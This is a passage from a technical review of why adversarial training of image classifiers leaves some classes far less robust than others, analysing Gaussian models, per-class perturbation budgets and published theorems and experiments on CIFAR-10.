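A perturbation of size r can lower the second term by at most r times the dual norm of the gradient. The lead therefore reaches zero at about

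r = g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖,

with the Euclidean norm for a Euclidean budget and the sum of absolute values for a budget in the maximum norm. If there are several rivals, the smallest of their distances counts. The input margin is thus roughly the score margin divided by the gradient norm. For a linear classifier the formula is exact. *FaiR-N* (2020), which presents a method for training networks on tabular data, quotes the Euclidean form for two classes from Elsayed and colleagues. The method itself uses a cheaper approximation, because training on a distance that contains gradients would require second derivatives.

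A class can be classified confidently and still lie close to the boundary, so dividing by the gradient norm matters when comparing classes. In an example constructed for this report, one image has a score lead of 2 and a gradient norm of 100, and another has a lead of 1 and a gradient norm of 25. Their estimated distances to the boundary are 0.02 and 0.04. By this estimate, an attacker with a budget of 8/255, or 0.031, can push the first image across the boundary but not the second, even though the first has the larger lead.

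The distance estimate also depends on which scores it uses. *FaiR-N* states the formula for the outputs of the softmax layer, which turns raw scores into probabilities. For a linear two-class model with a raw score lead of z, the true distance to the boundary is z/‖∇z‖, but the softmax version gives sinh(z)/‖∇z‖. At z = 3, the softmax estimate is 3.3 times too large (own calculation). The error grows with confidence, so softmax outputs overestimate the margin most for classes the model classifies confidently. Even with raw scores, the gradient of a deep network can change between the image and the boundary, so the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true distance.

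Sun, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training*, counted attack steps instead. They trained a ResNet-18 adversarially on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with up to 1,000 PGD steps of 0.4/255 each, within a budget of 8/255. For each class, they recorded the average number of steps needed to cause a mistake. Classes that took more steps tended to have higher robust accuracy.

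This correlation supports the idea that weak classes lie nearer the boundary, but it is not independent evidence. As Sun and colleagues note, the average number of steps is the sum, over all steps, of the share of inputs that the attack has not yet broken. Robust accuracy is that same share at the end of the attack, so the two numbers partly measure the same thing. Steps are also an imperfect unit of distance, because twenty steps in a constant direction are enough to reach the edge of the budget, and the remaining steps only search within it (own calculation). The network had also already been adversarially trained, so its distances reflect both the original difficulty of each class and the effect of retraining on the boundary.

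### What should happen when each class has its own budget

An experimenter can test the boundary-shift account directly by giving the classes different training budgets. Let ε₋ be the budget of the compact class and ε₊ that of the diffuse class, and start with equal variances (K = 1), so that the labels stand for two equally spread classes. The attack moves the mean at h = √d·η down to h − √d·ε₊ and the mean at −h up to −h + √d·ε₋. With equal spreads and class sizes, the best boundary lies halfway between the shifted means:

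c = −√d·(ε₊ − ε₋)/2.

Lee and colleagues prove in an appendix that the boundary moves away from the class with the larger budget by half the difference between the two shifts. The wrong class appears in the theorem's opening sentence, but the direction is correct in its inequalities and proof.

Suppose d = 2, η = 2, both variances are 1, the training budgets are 0.6 and 0.4, and the test budget is 0.5 for both classes. The class with the larger training budget then has a robust error of 1.2%, and the other class 2.4%. With equal training budgets, both would have 1.7% (own calculation). Unequal training budgets can therefore create a gap between two equally hard classes.

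Lee and colleagues tested the direction of the shift on real images. They used TRADES to train three networks to distinguish birds from cats in CIFAR-10, varying the training budget of each class, then attacked all three with 20-step PGD at a budget of 6/255. Accuracy was similar where the training budgets were identical. Where they differed, the class with the larger budget had higher accuracy on unperturbed images and higher robust accuracy. A boundary that moved away from that class would explain both improvements. The improvement on unperturbed images is the stronger evidence for this shift, because there would be no reason to expect it if a larger budget only taught the network to resist stronger attacks on that class.

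The experiment confirms the direction of the shift but not its size, and it involves only two classes. Lee and colleagues also isolated the effect of budgets on all ten CIFAR-10 classes. Their method, DAFA, gives harder classes larger budgets and easier classes smaller ones, and also reweights each class's loss. Changing only the budgets raised robust accuracy on the worst class from 21.3% to 23.6%, while average robust accuracy fell from 49.8% to 49.5%. Reweighting alone raised the worst class to 28.1%. The budget change therefore helped the worst class, as predicted, but at the settings they chose, the gain was about a third as large as the gain from reweighting.

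### When the classes also differ in spread

In *Combining Adversaries with Anti-adversaries in Training*, Zhou, Yang and Wu analyse the model with unequal variances, using a budget of ε for the compact class and ρε for the diffuse class. Their formulas match those of Theorem 2, except that the average budget, ε(1 + ρ)/2, replaces ε in the distance between the shifted means, and the formula for each class's standard error adds back that class's own budget. The optimal boundary is the one for a uniform budget of the average size, moved by √d·ε(ρ − 1)/2 towards the compact class (own restatement).

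Zhou and colleagues prove that, provided K is not too large, increasing ρ lowers both errors of the diffuse class and raises both errors of the compact class. The table shows this for the illustrative case, where the compact class's training budget stays at 0.5 and the test budget is 0.5 for both classes (own calculations).

| Training budget, diffuse class | Standard error, compact class | Standard error, diffuse class | Robust error, compact class | Robust error, diffuse class |
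|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50% | 1.48% | 3.1% | 4.7% |
| 0.71 | 0.69% | 1.20% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| 0.935 | 0.96% | 0.96% | 5.1% | 3.3% |
| 1.5 | 2.03% | 0.54% | 9.0% | 2.0% |

Raising the diffuse class's budget by about 40% closes the robust gap, and raising it by 87% closes the standard gap. No single budget closes both, because equal standard error rates require a boundary nearer the compact class, and an attack at a uniform test budget takes more standardised margin from that class whatever the fixed boundary.

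A later version of the analysis, *Adversarial Training with Anti-adversaries* (Zhou, Wu and Yang, 2023), overstates the benefit by claiming that the absolute gaps in standard and robust error keep shrinking as ρ grows. A gap stops shrinking once the two classes' errors are equal. The last row of the table satisfies the paper's condition on K, yet the standard gap is 1.5 points in the opposite direction, larger than the original gap of 1.0.

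Both versions also consider anti-adversarial perturbations, which lower the loss by pushing an input away from the boundary, so they act as a negative budget in the formulas. If training perturbs the compact class anti-adversarially and the diffuse class adversarially, the signed budgets differ by the sum of their sizes, so small perturbations can move the boundary a long way. In the illustrative case, a budget of 0.061 in each direction closes the standard gap, whereas purely adversarial training needed budgets of 0.5 and 0.935 (own calculation).

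Zhou and colleagues argue that this combination is better because it covers a wider range of boundary positions. In the symmetric model, however, the weights don't depend on the budgets, so two pairs of budgets that give the same boundary give the same classifier. The standard and robust errors in the third row of the table apply to both. Adversarial budgets alone can reach every position between the equal-error rule and the robust optimum. Moving the boundary further towards the compact class raises both average errors and reverses the standard gap.

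The equivalence no longer holds when the data contain weak features, coordinates whose class means are only ±γ. In this model, the offset absorbs any difference between the budgets by shifting the boundary towards one of the classes, so the weights depend only on the average budget. Training discards a feature once that average exceeds γ (own derivation). Budgets of 0.5 and 0.935 average 0.72 and would discard every feature with γ below that. Budgets of −0.061 and 0.061 average zero and would keep them all, which helps standard accuracy but leaves the classifier open to attacks on those features.

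### Why another theory recommends smaller budgets for hard classes

Lee and colleagues give harder classes larger perturbation budgets. Wei, Wang and colleagues (*CFA*, 2023) recommend giving them smaller ones, based on a theoretical model in which the hard class loses accuracy because of which features the classifier uses.

Their inputs have one strong coordinate and d weak ones. The strong coordinate is +1 or −1 and matches the label with probability p, which is higher for the easy class than for the hard class. Each weak coordinate is normal with mean η times the label and standard deviation 1. A classifier adds the strong coordinate to 1/w times the sum of the weak ones and predicts the sign of the total, so a larger w means more reliance on the strong coordinate. For a class with reliability p, accuracy under a budget ε on the weak coordinates is

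p·Φ( (w + d(η − ε))/√d ) + (1 − p)·Φ( (−w + d(η − ε))/√d ).

For ε below η, this is highest at w = ln( p/(1 − p) ) / ( 2(η − ε) ) (own derivation). The formula reproduces two of Wei and colleagues' theorems. A larger training budget increases the best w, because η − ε shrinks, and the hard class reaches its best standard accuracy at a smaller w than the easy class, because its p is smaller. They also prove that increasing w beyond the easy class's best point lowers the hard class's standard accuracy more than the easy class's, and that increasing w always raises the hard class's robust accuracy by less. The robust-accuracy result holds for every w if the test budget is at least η, so that the attack can cancel or reverse the weak coordinates (own check).

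As an example of the size of the effect (own calculation), let d = 100 and η = 0.2, with p = 0.95 for the easy class and p = 0.80 for the hard class. Raising the training budget from 0 to 0.15 increases the w that minimizes the average error from 4.9 to 19.5. The standard error grows from 0.9% to 2.4% on the easy class and from 1.8% to 9.6% on the hard class. At a test budget of 0.2, robust accuracy rises from 67% to 93% on the easy class but only from 61% to 78% on the hard class.

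Wei and colleagues conclude that strong attacks during training harm hard classes. Their method sets the budget of class k to (λ + tₖ)·ε, where tₖ is the class's robust accuracy on the training data in the previous epoch and λ is a constant, so weaker classes get smaller budgets. But the theorems vary a single budget that both classes share, so they do not show what happens when only the hard class's budget changes. The classifier in the model also has no offset, so its boundary cannot shift in favour of one class, the effect that Lee and colleagues rely on.

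The two recommendations therefore rest on different mechanisms. DAFA moves budget from an easier class to a harder one, so the average budget stays the same. In the Gaussian model, this moves the boundary without discarding more features. A smaller budget for the hard class lowers the average and may preserve features that class needs, but it also moves the boundary towards the class. Neither theory includes both effects, so neither can predict which is larger in a deep network.

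Published comparisons give only partial help. When Lee and colleagues tested several methods on CIFAR-10 with a strong attack, Wei and colleagues' method raised the worst class's robust accuracy from 21.3% to 27.6%. But that method also changes the regularisation of each class and averages the weights of selected checkpoints, so the gain may not come from the budgets.

Sun and colleagues also use weaker perturbations for classes that are easy to attack, stopping each attack near the boundary. In the same comparison, their method raised the worst class's accuracy on unperturbed images from 65.7% to 74.0% but lowered its robust accuracy to 17.8%. Sun and colleagues report improvements for the worst class in their own experiments. One would expect a smaller average budget to raise standard accuracy and lower robustness. The two experiments that change only the budgets, one on birds and cats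 and one on all ten classes, support giving harder classes larger budgets, but both come from Lee and colleagues and use TRADES.

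## Does a larger training budget widen the gap?

Most adversarial training uses one budget for every class, so the effect of raising that shared budget matters more in practice. Ma, Wang and Liu argue in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness* (2022) that a larger training budget raises average robust accuracy but also makes robust accuracy more unequal between classes. They support this with experiments on images and with theorems about two Gaussian classes.

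### Robust accuracy at four training budgets

They trained three networks on CIFAR-10 (ResNet18, ResNet50 and the wide network WRN-32-10) with training budgets of 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255. They attacked every network at test budgets of 16/255 and 20/255, at least twice the usual 8/255. One attack was the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single full-sized step in the direction given by the gradient. The other two, 20-step PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, search for longer and find many more successful perturbations.

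For ResNet50 under the one-step attack at 16/255, Ma and colleagues list the robust accuracy of four classes, in per cent:

| Training budget | Cat | Deer | Horse | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 12.0 | 17.5 | 39.9 | 34.2 |
| 8/255 | 10.9 | 16.7 | 49.6 | 53.5 |
| 12/255 | 8.9 | 13.7 | 50.4 | 60.4 |
| 16/255 | 7.8 | 13.7 | 51.4 | 62.4 |

Ships gained 28.2 points and horses 11.5, while cats lost 4.2 and deer 3.8. Ma and colleagues conclude that adversarial training trades accuracy on the vulnerable classes for a higher average.

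To summarise all ten classes in one number, they use the variance of class-wise robust accuracy. If pᵢ is the robust accuracy of class i, p̄ is the mean over classes and L is the number of classes, this is

(1/L) Σ (pᵢ − p̄)².

With two classes, the variance equals a quarter of the squared robust gap. The next table gives the average and variance of the same ResNet50's robust accuracy over all ten classes, for the three attacks at 16/255.

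| Training budget | One step: average | One step: variance | PGD: average | PGD: variance | Carlini-Wagner: average | Carlini-Wagner: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 28.89% | 0.0124 | 3.34% | 0.0007 | 3.47% | 0.0007 |
| 8/255 | 37.74% | 0.0236 | 13.13% | 0.0056 | 14.06% | 0.0068 |
| 12/255 | 39.28% | 0.0315 | 20.88% | 0.0107 | 20.19% | 0.0116 |
| 16/255 | 41.26% | 0.0389 | 23.92% | 0.0154 | 22.56% | 0.0161 |

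Both quantities rise with the training budget under every attack. The other two networks follow the same pattern, and Ma and colleagues also report it for CIFAR-100 and TRADES. The size of the increase varies by network. Under the one-step attack, the variance triples for ResNet50 but rises only from 0.0230 to 0.0273 for WRN-32-10. The published one-step results for WRN-32-10 at 20/255 almost exactly repeat its PGD results at 16/255, which suggests a copying error, so they are best ignored.

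### How much of the rise is arithmetic

When average robust accuracy is near 3%, no class can be far above the others without raising the average. With ten classes averaging 3.34%, the most unequal result possible is one class at 33.4% and nine at zero, which gives a variance of 0.0100. The network trained at 16/255 averaged 23.92%, with a measured variance of 0.0154 (own calculation). Judged by variance, even the most unfair network possible at an average of 3.34% would therefore count as fairer than the one trained at 16/255.

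The Gaussian model gives a rough estimate of how much of the increase this explains. In that model, a robust accuracy of p corresponds to a standardised margin z under attack, with Φ(z) = p. If two classes have slightly different margins, their accuracies differ by about φ(z) times that difference, and φ(z) is small when nearly every input fails. Under PGD, the average rises from 3.34% to 23.92%, so φ(z) grows from 0.074 to 0.310. The same spread of margins would then produce about 17 times the variance, and the measured variance rose about 22-fold. The corresponding figures for the Carlini-Wagner attack are 15 and 23. Under the one-step attack, where the average changed less, the same spread would have produced 1.3 times the variance, but the measured variance rose 3.1-fold (own calculations). On this estimate, most of the increase under the two stronger attacks would have occurred even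 if the differences in margin between classes had stayed the same.

This arithmetic cannot explain the falls for cat and deer, because each is a drop in a single class's accuracy. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so the sampling error of the cat result is about 1.3 points (own calculation), well below the fall of 4.2 points. Ma and colleagues do not report how much the results vary between training runs, so one of the runs may have been unusual.

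A more serious weakness is that they report class accuracies only for the one-step attack. At a training budget of 4/255, 28.89% of all images withstood the one-step attack but only 3.34% withstood PGD. At 16/255, the figures were 41.26% and 23.92%. The one-step attack therefore overstates the robustness of the network trained at 4/255 far more than that of the one trained at 16/255. If accuracy on cats had fallen in the same proportion as average accuracy when PGD replaced the one-step attack, robust accuracy on cats would have been 1.4% at 4/255 and 4.5% at 16/255 (own calculation, for illustration only). The experiment shows that cats became easier to fool with a single step, but not whether they became easier to fool with the best available attack.

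The variance is better suited to comparing training methods with similar average robust accuracy. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* uses it to compare methods on ResNet-18 under three multi-step attacks, and also reports each class's accuracy.

### A Gaussian model with separate training and test budgets

To explain their results, Ma and colleagues generalise the two-Gaussian model. They let the classes differ in size as well as in spread, and they distinguish the training budget, ε_train, from the test budget, ε_test. They also let the two means lie at different distances from the origin, but a linear rule can place its boundary anywhere, so only the distance between the means matters, and the means can stay at ±(η, ..., η) (own observation). Their label −1 belongs to the class with the larger variance, which is the diffuse class here.

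Theorem 5.3 gives the robust error of each class. Its formulas match those for a single budget, except that the training budget determines where the boundary lies and the test budget determines how far the attacker moves the inputs. Ma and colleagues' closed form for the boundary omits factors of d, so it is correct only in one dimension (our own check). The arguments below use the correct boundary.

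Their formulas also contain what they call a positive constant K. It is not the ratio of standard deviations that K denotes here, so call it κ. Let α be the share of all inputs that belong to the compact class. The proof of the theorem then gives

κ = d·ln( Kα/(1 − α) ).

The constant combines the two possible sources of a gap in this model, unequal spread and unequal class size. It is positive as long as the diffuse class is less than K times as common as the compact one. When the classes are equally common, it equals d·ln K, and the boundary is the one Xu and colleagues derived.

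With equal spreads (K = 1), let the majority class be R times as common as the minority class. Then κ = d·ln R, and the standardised margins under attack are

√d(η − ε_test)/σ ± σ·ln R / ( 2√d(η − ε_train) ),

with the plus sign for the majority class. A larger training budget shrinks η − ε_train and so pushes the two margins further apart. If the classes are also equally common, ln R is zero and both classes have the same robust error at every training budget.

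This undermines the explanation that Ma and colleagues give for their experiments. They assume equal variances "for simplicity" and argue that training with a larger budget favours the more robust class. But when the variances are equal, the more robust class is the more common one, and the classes in CIFAR-10 are all equally common.

The equal-variance case also fails to match the change in average performance seen in the experiments. With d = 2, η = 2, σ = 1, R = 4 and a test budget of 0.5, raising the training budget from 0 to 0.5 lowers the majority class's robust error from 0.90% to 0.72% but raises the minority class's from 3.03% to 3.64%. The average weighted by class size falls slightly, from 1.32% to 1.30%, while the plain average over classes rises from 1.96% to 2.18% (own calculations). The CIFAR-10 test set is balanced, so results on it reflect the plain average, which improved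 in the experiments. This model can therefore explain the results only if the classes have unequal spread.

### The objection to Theorem 5.7

In Theorem 5.7, Ma and colleagues assume equal variances and set upper limits on both budgets. They claim that the variance of class-wise robust accuracy is then at least as large after adversarial training as after natural training.

Their proof writes each robust gap as a difference in margins multiplied by a value of the normal density. Adversarial training increases the difference in margins by a factor of η/(η − ε_train), but it may also lower the density, so they need a bound on that loss. In the notation used here, they arrive at the following lower bound for the ratio of the two variances:

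exp( −κ³σ³ / ( d⁴(η − ε_test)(η − ε_train) ) ) · ( η/(η − ε_train) )².

They then state that this is at least 1. *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (2023) objects that the step leading to the bound lacks adequate justification, and that the bound is smaller than 1 when both budgets are small. The second objection is correct because, as ε_train approaches zero, the squared factor approaches 1 while the exponential stays below 1. Ma and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

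The objections invalidate the proof, but the theorem's conclusion is true and follows from the margins given above (own derivation). Write them as m + s for the majority class and m − s for the minority class, where only s depends on the training budget. The robust gap is

Φ(m + s) − Φ(m − s),

and its derivative with respect to s is φ(m + s) + φ(m − s), which is always positive. Since s grows with ε_train, the gap is larger after adversarial training than after natural training for every training budget below η, and the limits that Ma and colleagues place on the budgets are unnecessary. The result still concerns only classes of unequal size. On balanced data with equal variances, both gaps are zero, and the ratio in the theorem has no meaning.

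### Theorem 5.5 and a case in which the gap first shrinks

In Theorem 5.5, the broader claim, Ma and colleagues state that the variance of class-wise robust accuracy increases with the training budget whenever the class labelled −1 has at least as large a variance as the other. In the proof, they observe that a larger training budget lowers the robust error of the compact class and raises that of the diffuse class, which is correct because the boundary moves towards the diffuse class. They then conclude that the squared difference between the two errors must grow, but this holds only if the diffuse class already has the higher robust error.

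A larger training budget does not always widen the gap, as the illustrative case (d = 2, η = 2, variances of 1 and 2) shows at a test budget of 0.5. The previous section found that the compact class has the higher robust error after natural training, while the diffuse class has the higher robust error after training at 0.5. The gap must therefore pass through zero at some training budget between 0 and 0.5. The table shows how it changes (own calculations).

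| Training budget | Robust error, compact class | Robust error, diffuse class | Average robust error | Diffuse minus compact (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25% | 3.74% | 3.99% | −0.52 |
| 0.1 | 4.00% | 3.90% | 3.95% | −0.09 |
| 0.2 | 3.75% | 4.08% | 3.92% | +0.33 |
| 0.5 | 3.06% | 4.68% | 3.87% | +1.62 |
| 1.0 | 2.03% | 6.04% | 4.03% | +4.01 |

As the training budget grows to about 0.12, the two errors converge until they are equal, so the variance falls to zero before it starts to rise. The stated conditions allow this case. The classes are equally common, so κ is 2·ln √2 = 0.69, which is positive, and the relevant training budgets are no larger than the test budget, as Ma and colleagues assume.

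A weaker version of the theorem is true (own derivation). The diffuse class's robust error minus the compact class's always rises with the training budget. This difference is positive once the training budget equals the test budget, because the classifier that is optimal against that attack has a larger standardised margin on the compact class. The variance therefore either rises throughout or falls to zero and then rises.

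Whether a larger training budget widens the gap depends on the test budget. In the illustrative case, the original theorem holds at test budgets below about 0.36, the threshold found earlier for the natural boundary. At a test budget of zero, it reproduces Xu and colleagues' result for standard error. In the four-dimensional example (η = 1, σ = 1, K = 2), where the classes overlap more, the theorem holds at a test budget of 0.25. At that test budget, raising the training budget from 0 to 0.25 widens the robust gap from 5.6 to 13.6 points (own calculation).

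In the last row of the table, the training budget exceeds the test budget, which is outside the range that Ma and colleagues consider. The average robust error starts to rise again there while the gap keeps widening, so the wider gap no longer comes with better average robustness.

### Why a moving boundary is too small an effect

In the illustrative case, training at the test budget improves average robust accuracy by only 0.12 points over natural training. For ResNet50 under PGD, raising the training budget from 4/255 to 16/255 improved average robust accuracy by 20.6 points. Adversarial training must therefore do more to a network than move its decision boundary. It may also stop the network from relying on features that an attacker can reverse.

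With such features added, the Gaussian model predicts a large improvement in average robust accuracy, but it also predicts that the gap narrows instead of widening. The earlier extension of the illustrative case has 32 extra coordinates whose class means are only ±0.25. The natural optimum relies on these coordinates, and at the same test budget of 0.5 its robust errors are 21.2% for the compact class and 11.1% for the diffuse class. Training at 0.5 discards them and lowers the errors to 3.1% and 4.7%. The average robust error falls from 16.1% to 3.9%, and the gap shrinks from 10.1 points to 1.6 (own calculations). Theorem 5.5 does not cover this case, because it assumes that every coordinate separates the classes equally well. Since a model can match the sharp rise in average robust accuracy seen in networks and still predict a narrower gap, the theorem does not explain why the measured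 gap widened.

Ma and colleagues also describe the joint rise of average robustness and variance as a trade-off, but one of their experiments suggests that the trade-off is not strict. They added a penalty to the training objective, proportional to the variance of the classes' average losses under attack. For ResNet18, trained and tested with PGD at 16/255, the penalty reduced the variance from 0.0128 to 0.0106, while average robust accuracy went from 22.50% to 22.79%. Without repeated runs, this gain is too small to be treated as an improvement, but there is no sign that the penalty lowered average accuracy.

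Under the Gaussian model, moving the boundary to equalize the two classes' robust errors should raise the average robust error only slightly, because the classes' densities under attack are equal at the robust optimum. In the illustrative case, this closes a gap of 1.62 points and raises the average by 0.07 points (own calculation).

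## Why do classes with close neighbours fare worst?

In the Gaussian model, raising the budget has the same effect on robust errors as moving the two class means closer together. Lee and colleagues therefore argue that a class's closeness to other classes matters most. Distance alone can create a gap when there are three or more classes, but with only two, a gap still requires unequal spread, because equally spread classes have equal errors at any distance.

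### Two classes at an adjustable distance

Lee and colleagues start from the model of Xu and colleagues and let the mean of the compact class slide away from the diffuse class. Only the distance between the means affects the errors, so the means can stay at ±(η, ..., η) here while η varies. Half the distance between them in each coordinate of input space is then η. Let g = η − ε, with ε = 0 for natural training. The error formulas are those of Xu and colleagues, with g in place of η:

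A = 2√d·g / ((K² − 1)σ) and q = 2 ln K / (K² − 1).

Theorem 1 concerns the error of the diffuse class at the optimum,

Φ( −KA + √(A² + q) ).

This is its standard error after natural training and its robust error after robust training, and in both cases it falls as the distance grows. According to Theorem 2, the gap between the two classes,

Φ( −KA + √(A² + q) ) − Φ( A − K√(A² + q) ),

also falls as the distance grows.

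Lee and colleagues prove Theorem 2 by differentiating this formula, but a shorter argument gives the same result (own derivation). Suppose both means move a small step outwards while the boundary stays fixed. The two densities are equal at the optimal boundary, so both errors fall by the same amount and the gap does not change. The boundary then moves towards the compact class, whereas it moves away from that class when an attacker brings the means together. This lowers the diffuse class's error and raises the compact class's by the same amount, which narrows the gap.

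Distance and budget enter these formulas only through g, so a budget of 0.5 has the same effect on the robust errors as moving each mean inwards by 0.5 per coordinate. The table shows this at three distances, using the spreads of the illustrative case (d = 2, variances of 1 and 2; own calculations).

| Half the distance per coordinate, η | Diffuse class, standard error, natural optimum | Standard gap, natural optimum (points) | Diffuse class, robust error, robust optimum at ε = 0.5 | Robust gap, robust optimum (points) |
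|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.7% | 1.62 | 14.6% | 5.66 |
| 2.0 | 1.1% | 0.37 | 4.7% | 1.62 |
| 2.5 | 0.2% | 0.06 | 1.1% | 0.37 |

Each robust result equals the standard result one row higher. The increase from the standard gap to the robust gap is also larger for closer classes, at 4.0 points for the closest pair and 0.3 points for the most distant. Lee and colleagues prove this pattern in a corollary for classes that are far apart relative to their spread. The pattern holds as long as the diffuse class's mean stays on the correct side of the robust boundary (own derivation). This condition is the same limit on K that Tran and colleagues use.

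The equivalence does not hold for standard error. Under natural training, reducing η from 2 to 1.5 raises both classes' standard errors, to 3.1% and 4.7%. But robust training with η = 2 raises the diffuse class's standard error and lowers the compact class's.

When K = 1, each class's error is Φ(−√d·g/σ), which still falls as the distance grows, as in Theorem 1. But the two errors are always equal, so there is no gap for Theorem 2 to describe. Distance alone cannot make the errors differ, because it is the same for both classes. In the two-class theory, unequal spread creates the gap and distance determines its size. In the table, moving the means closer, from η = 2.5 to η = 1.5, multiplies the natural optimum's gap by about 26. Theorem 2 is therefore still an extension of the variance theory. This fits poorly with the paper's own measurements on CIFAR-10, where class accuracy follows distance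 and shows no clear relation to variance.

### Three classes of equal spread

With a third class, some classes can have closer neighbours than others. In an example constructed for this report, three equally common classes lie on a line with means at −5, 0 and 3, and each has a standard deviation of 1. The best boundaries are the midpoints between neighbouring means, −2.5 and 1.5. An attacker can move each input by 0.5.

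| Class mean | Distance to nearest neighbour | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5 | 0.6% | 2.3% |
| 0 | 3 | 7.3% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 3 | 6.7% | 15.9% |

The middle class has a standard error of Φ(−2.5) + Φ(−1.5), one term for each neighbour. The closer neighbour accounts for 6.7 of the 7.3 percentage points, so having a second neighbour matters much less here than having a close one. The class at 3 has only one neighbour and does nearly as badly as the middle class.

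The attack shrinks each distance from a mean to a boundary by 0.5, which gives the middle class a robust error of Φ(−2) + Φ(−1). The gap between the middle class and the one at −5 grows from 6.7 points in standard error to 15.9 in robust error. The same attack budget raises the middle class's error more because more of its inputs lie near a boundary.

Robust training does not change the classifier in this example, because the attack moves neighbouring classes towards each other by equal amounts and the best boundaries stay at the midpoints. The standard errors, and so the standard gap, stay the same. Distance alone therefore explains why robust errors are unequal, but not why the standard gap between cat and car tripled on CIFAR-10.

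Features too weak to survive an attack can supply that missing part (own calculation). The calculation adds 96 coordinates with standard deviation 1, 32 for each class, in which that class has mean 0.5 and the others have mean 0. These coordinates alone separate every pair of classes by 4 units. Combined with the original coordinate, they increase the distance between the close pair from 3 to 5 and between the other neighbouring pair from 5 to 6.4. Natural training then gives standard error rates of about 0.7% for the middle class and 0.07% for the class at −5. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 can reverse each weak coordinate, so robust training is assumed to discard them all, as it does with two classes. The standard error rates return to 7.3% and 0.6%, and the gap between them grows from 0.6 to 6.7 points. The classes have equal spreads and sizes throughout, and the close pair loses more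 accuracy because it depended more on the weak features.

### Moving the boundary with a close or a distant class

Lee and colleagues use a similar picture of three Gaussians with equal spread to argue that the hard class can lower its error with the least harm to another class by taking ground from its nearest neighbour. The numbers above support this (own calculations). To lower the middle class's robust error by one point, the closer boundary has to move by 0.04, which adds 1.04 points to the error of the class at 3. Getting the same reduction from the other boundary would take a move of 0.23 and add 1.59 points to the error of the class at −5.

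The shift that loses less accuracy soon stops helping, though, because the class at 3 is already weak. Once both errors reach about 17.0%, any further shift makes that class the worst of the three. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the worst class may change.

DAFA applies this idea to loss weights and budgets. For each pair of classes, it moves weight from the easier class to the harder one, and moves more when the network gives the easier class a high probability on images of the harder one. Under a strong attack on CIFAR-10, this raised the worst class's robust accuracy from 21.3% to 30.5%, while the average fell from 49.8% to 49.1%. An earlier method by Xu and colleagues, which adjusts each class according to its own accuracy, reached 25.8% for the worst class and 44.7% on average. These results suggest that taking accuracy from neighbours works better, but the methods also differ in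 other ways. For example, Xu and colleagues' method fine-tunes an already trained network. A cleaner test would run DAFA with the same similarity for every pair of classes.

TRADES has a coefficient that sets how strongly it penalises changes in prediction under attack. Tian and colleagues lowered it from 6 to 0.5 for a single neighbour of the cat class, dogs. Robust accuracy rose from 26.2% to 33.6% on cats and fell from 43.0% to 34.1% on dogs. The loss for cats had not changed, so the improvement must have come from the way the network treated dogs. Cats gained 7.4 points and dogs lost 8.9, which is close to the one-for-one trade that the Gaussian model predicts for small boundary shifts.

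Another experiment by Lee and colleagues shows where the two-class theory becomes unreliable. Giving harder classes larger budgets helped the worst class under TRADES, but under ordinary adversarial training with PGD it lowered that class's robust accuracy from 18.3% to 15.2% and its standard accuracy from 64.6% to 54.9%. When the task was only to tell birds from cats, however, larger budgets helped under PGD as well.

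Lee and colleagues suggest that the model can assign the region around the hard class's unperturbed images to a third class, because PGD training uses only perturbed images. As evidence, they found that when they trained on random points between each image and its perturbed version, larger budgets for hard classes raised the worst class's robust accuracy by about 2 points. The three-class Gaussian example does not reproduce the failure, since a larger budget for the middle class pushes both of its boundaries outwards.

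### Changing the neighbours of a class

Lee and colleagues tested whether neighbours affect a class's difficulty by training two five-class networks with TRADES. The first classified cats, horses, deer, dogs and birds, and the second classified cats, planes, ships, trucks and cars. Cat had the lowest robust accuracy of the five classes in the first task and the highest in the second.

Spread alone does not easily explain this reversal (own argument). If the more spread-out class always does worse, the first task implies that cats are more spread out than the other animals, and the second implies that they are less spread out than the vehicles. Vehicles should then be the hardest classes in the full ten-class task, but they are among the easiest. The distance theory fits all three results. Among vehicles, cat resembles the isolated class at −5 in the example, while cars still have trucks nearby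 and planes still have ships.

However, the swap changes more than distance. Vehicles also differ from animals in their backgrounds, shapes and variety, and a network can pick out the cats in the second task just by recognising that they are animals. The experiment shows that a class's difficulty depends on its competitors, but not which of their properties matters.

The second experiment follows the theorems more closely. Lee and colleagues trained two-class networks to separate birds, the harder class, from deer, horses or trucks, in order of increasing distance from birds. They chose these three because their accuracies are nearly equal when they are paired with one another, which suggests they are similarly difficult. As distance increased, accuracy on birds rose and the gap between the two classes narrowed. The difference between the results on unperturbed and attacked images also shrank,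 as their corollary predicts.

Several features of the design weaken this evidence. Lee and colleagues measured distance between the typical features of each class in the last hidden layer of a robust ten-class network, but the theorems concern distance in input space. According to their appendix, all the models were trained with TRADES, so the "standard" results appear to be the accuracy of robustly trained networks on unperturbed images. Theorem 1, however, describes natural training. With only three partners, any one measure would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six (own calculation).

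The theory predicts no accuracy gap when there are only two classes and both are equally spread out, so distance cannot be the only cause of the gap between birds and deer or horses. Birds may be more spread out than those two classes, or their distribution may differ in a way that a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction cannot represent.

Tian and colleagues tested the effect of a neighbour by removing it. An attack made the network classify 200 of the cats in the CIFAR-10 test set as dogs. When they retrained the network without any dog images, 119 of those 200 cats became robust. In the Gaussian example, removing the class at 3 would protect every input from the middle class that an attack had pushed across the boundary between them, because no other class lies on that side. With real images, the attack could still fool the network on about 40% of the 200 cats, which means that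 many cats near dogs also lie near another class.

*Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) extended a ten-class image task with new classes that were either similar or dissimilar in meaning to the original ones, keeping the network's backbone and training procedure fixed. As expected, predictions were generally more stable when the classes were well separated. This supports a link between similarity and average robustness. However, the paper compares ordinary classifiers with ones that first predict human-readable concepts, so it does not measure the accuracy gap between classes that adversarial training opens.

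### Which classes networks confuse

If close neighbours cause the errors, models should mistake images from a weak class mostly for a few similar classes. Tian and colleagues found this pattern on six data sets. In SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, attacks often made models read 6 as 8 or 8 as 6. In STL-10, which resembles CIFAR-10, attacks almost never made models label dogs as trucks.

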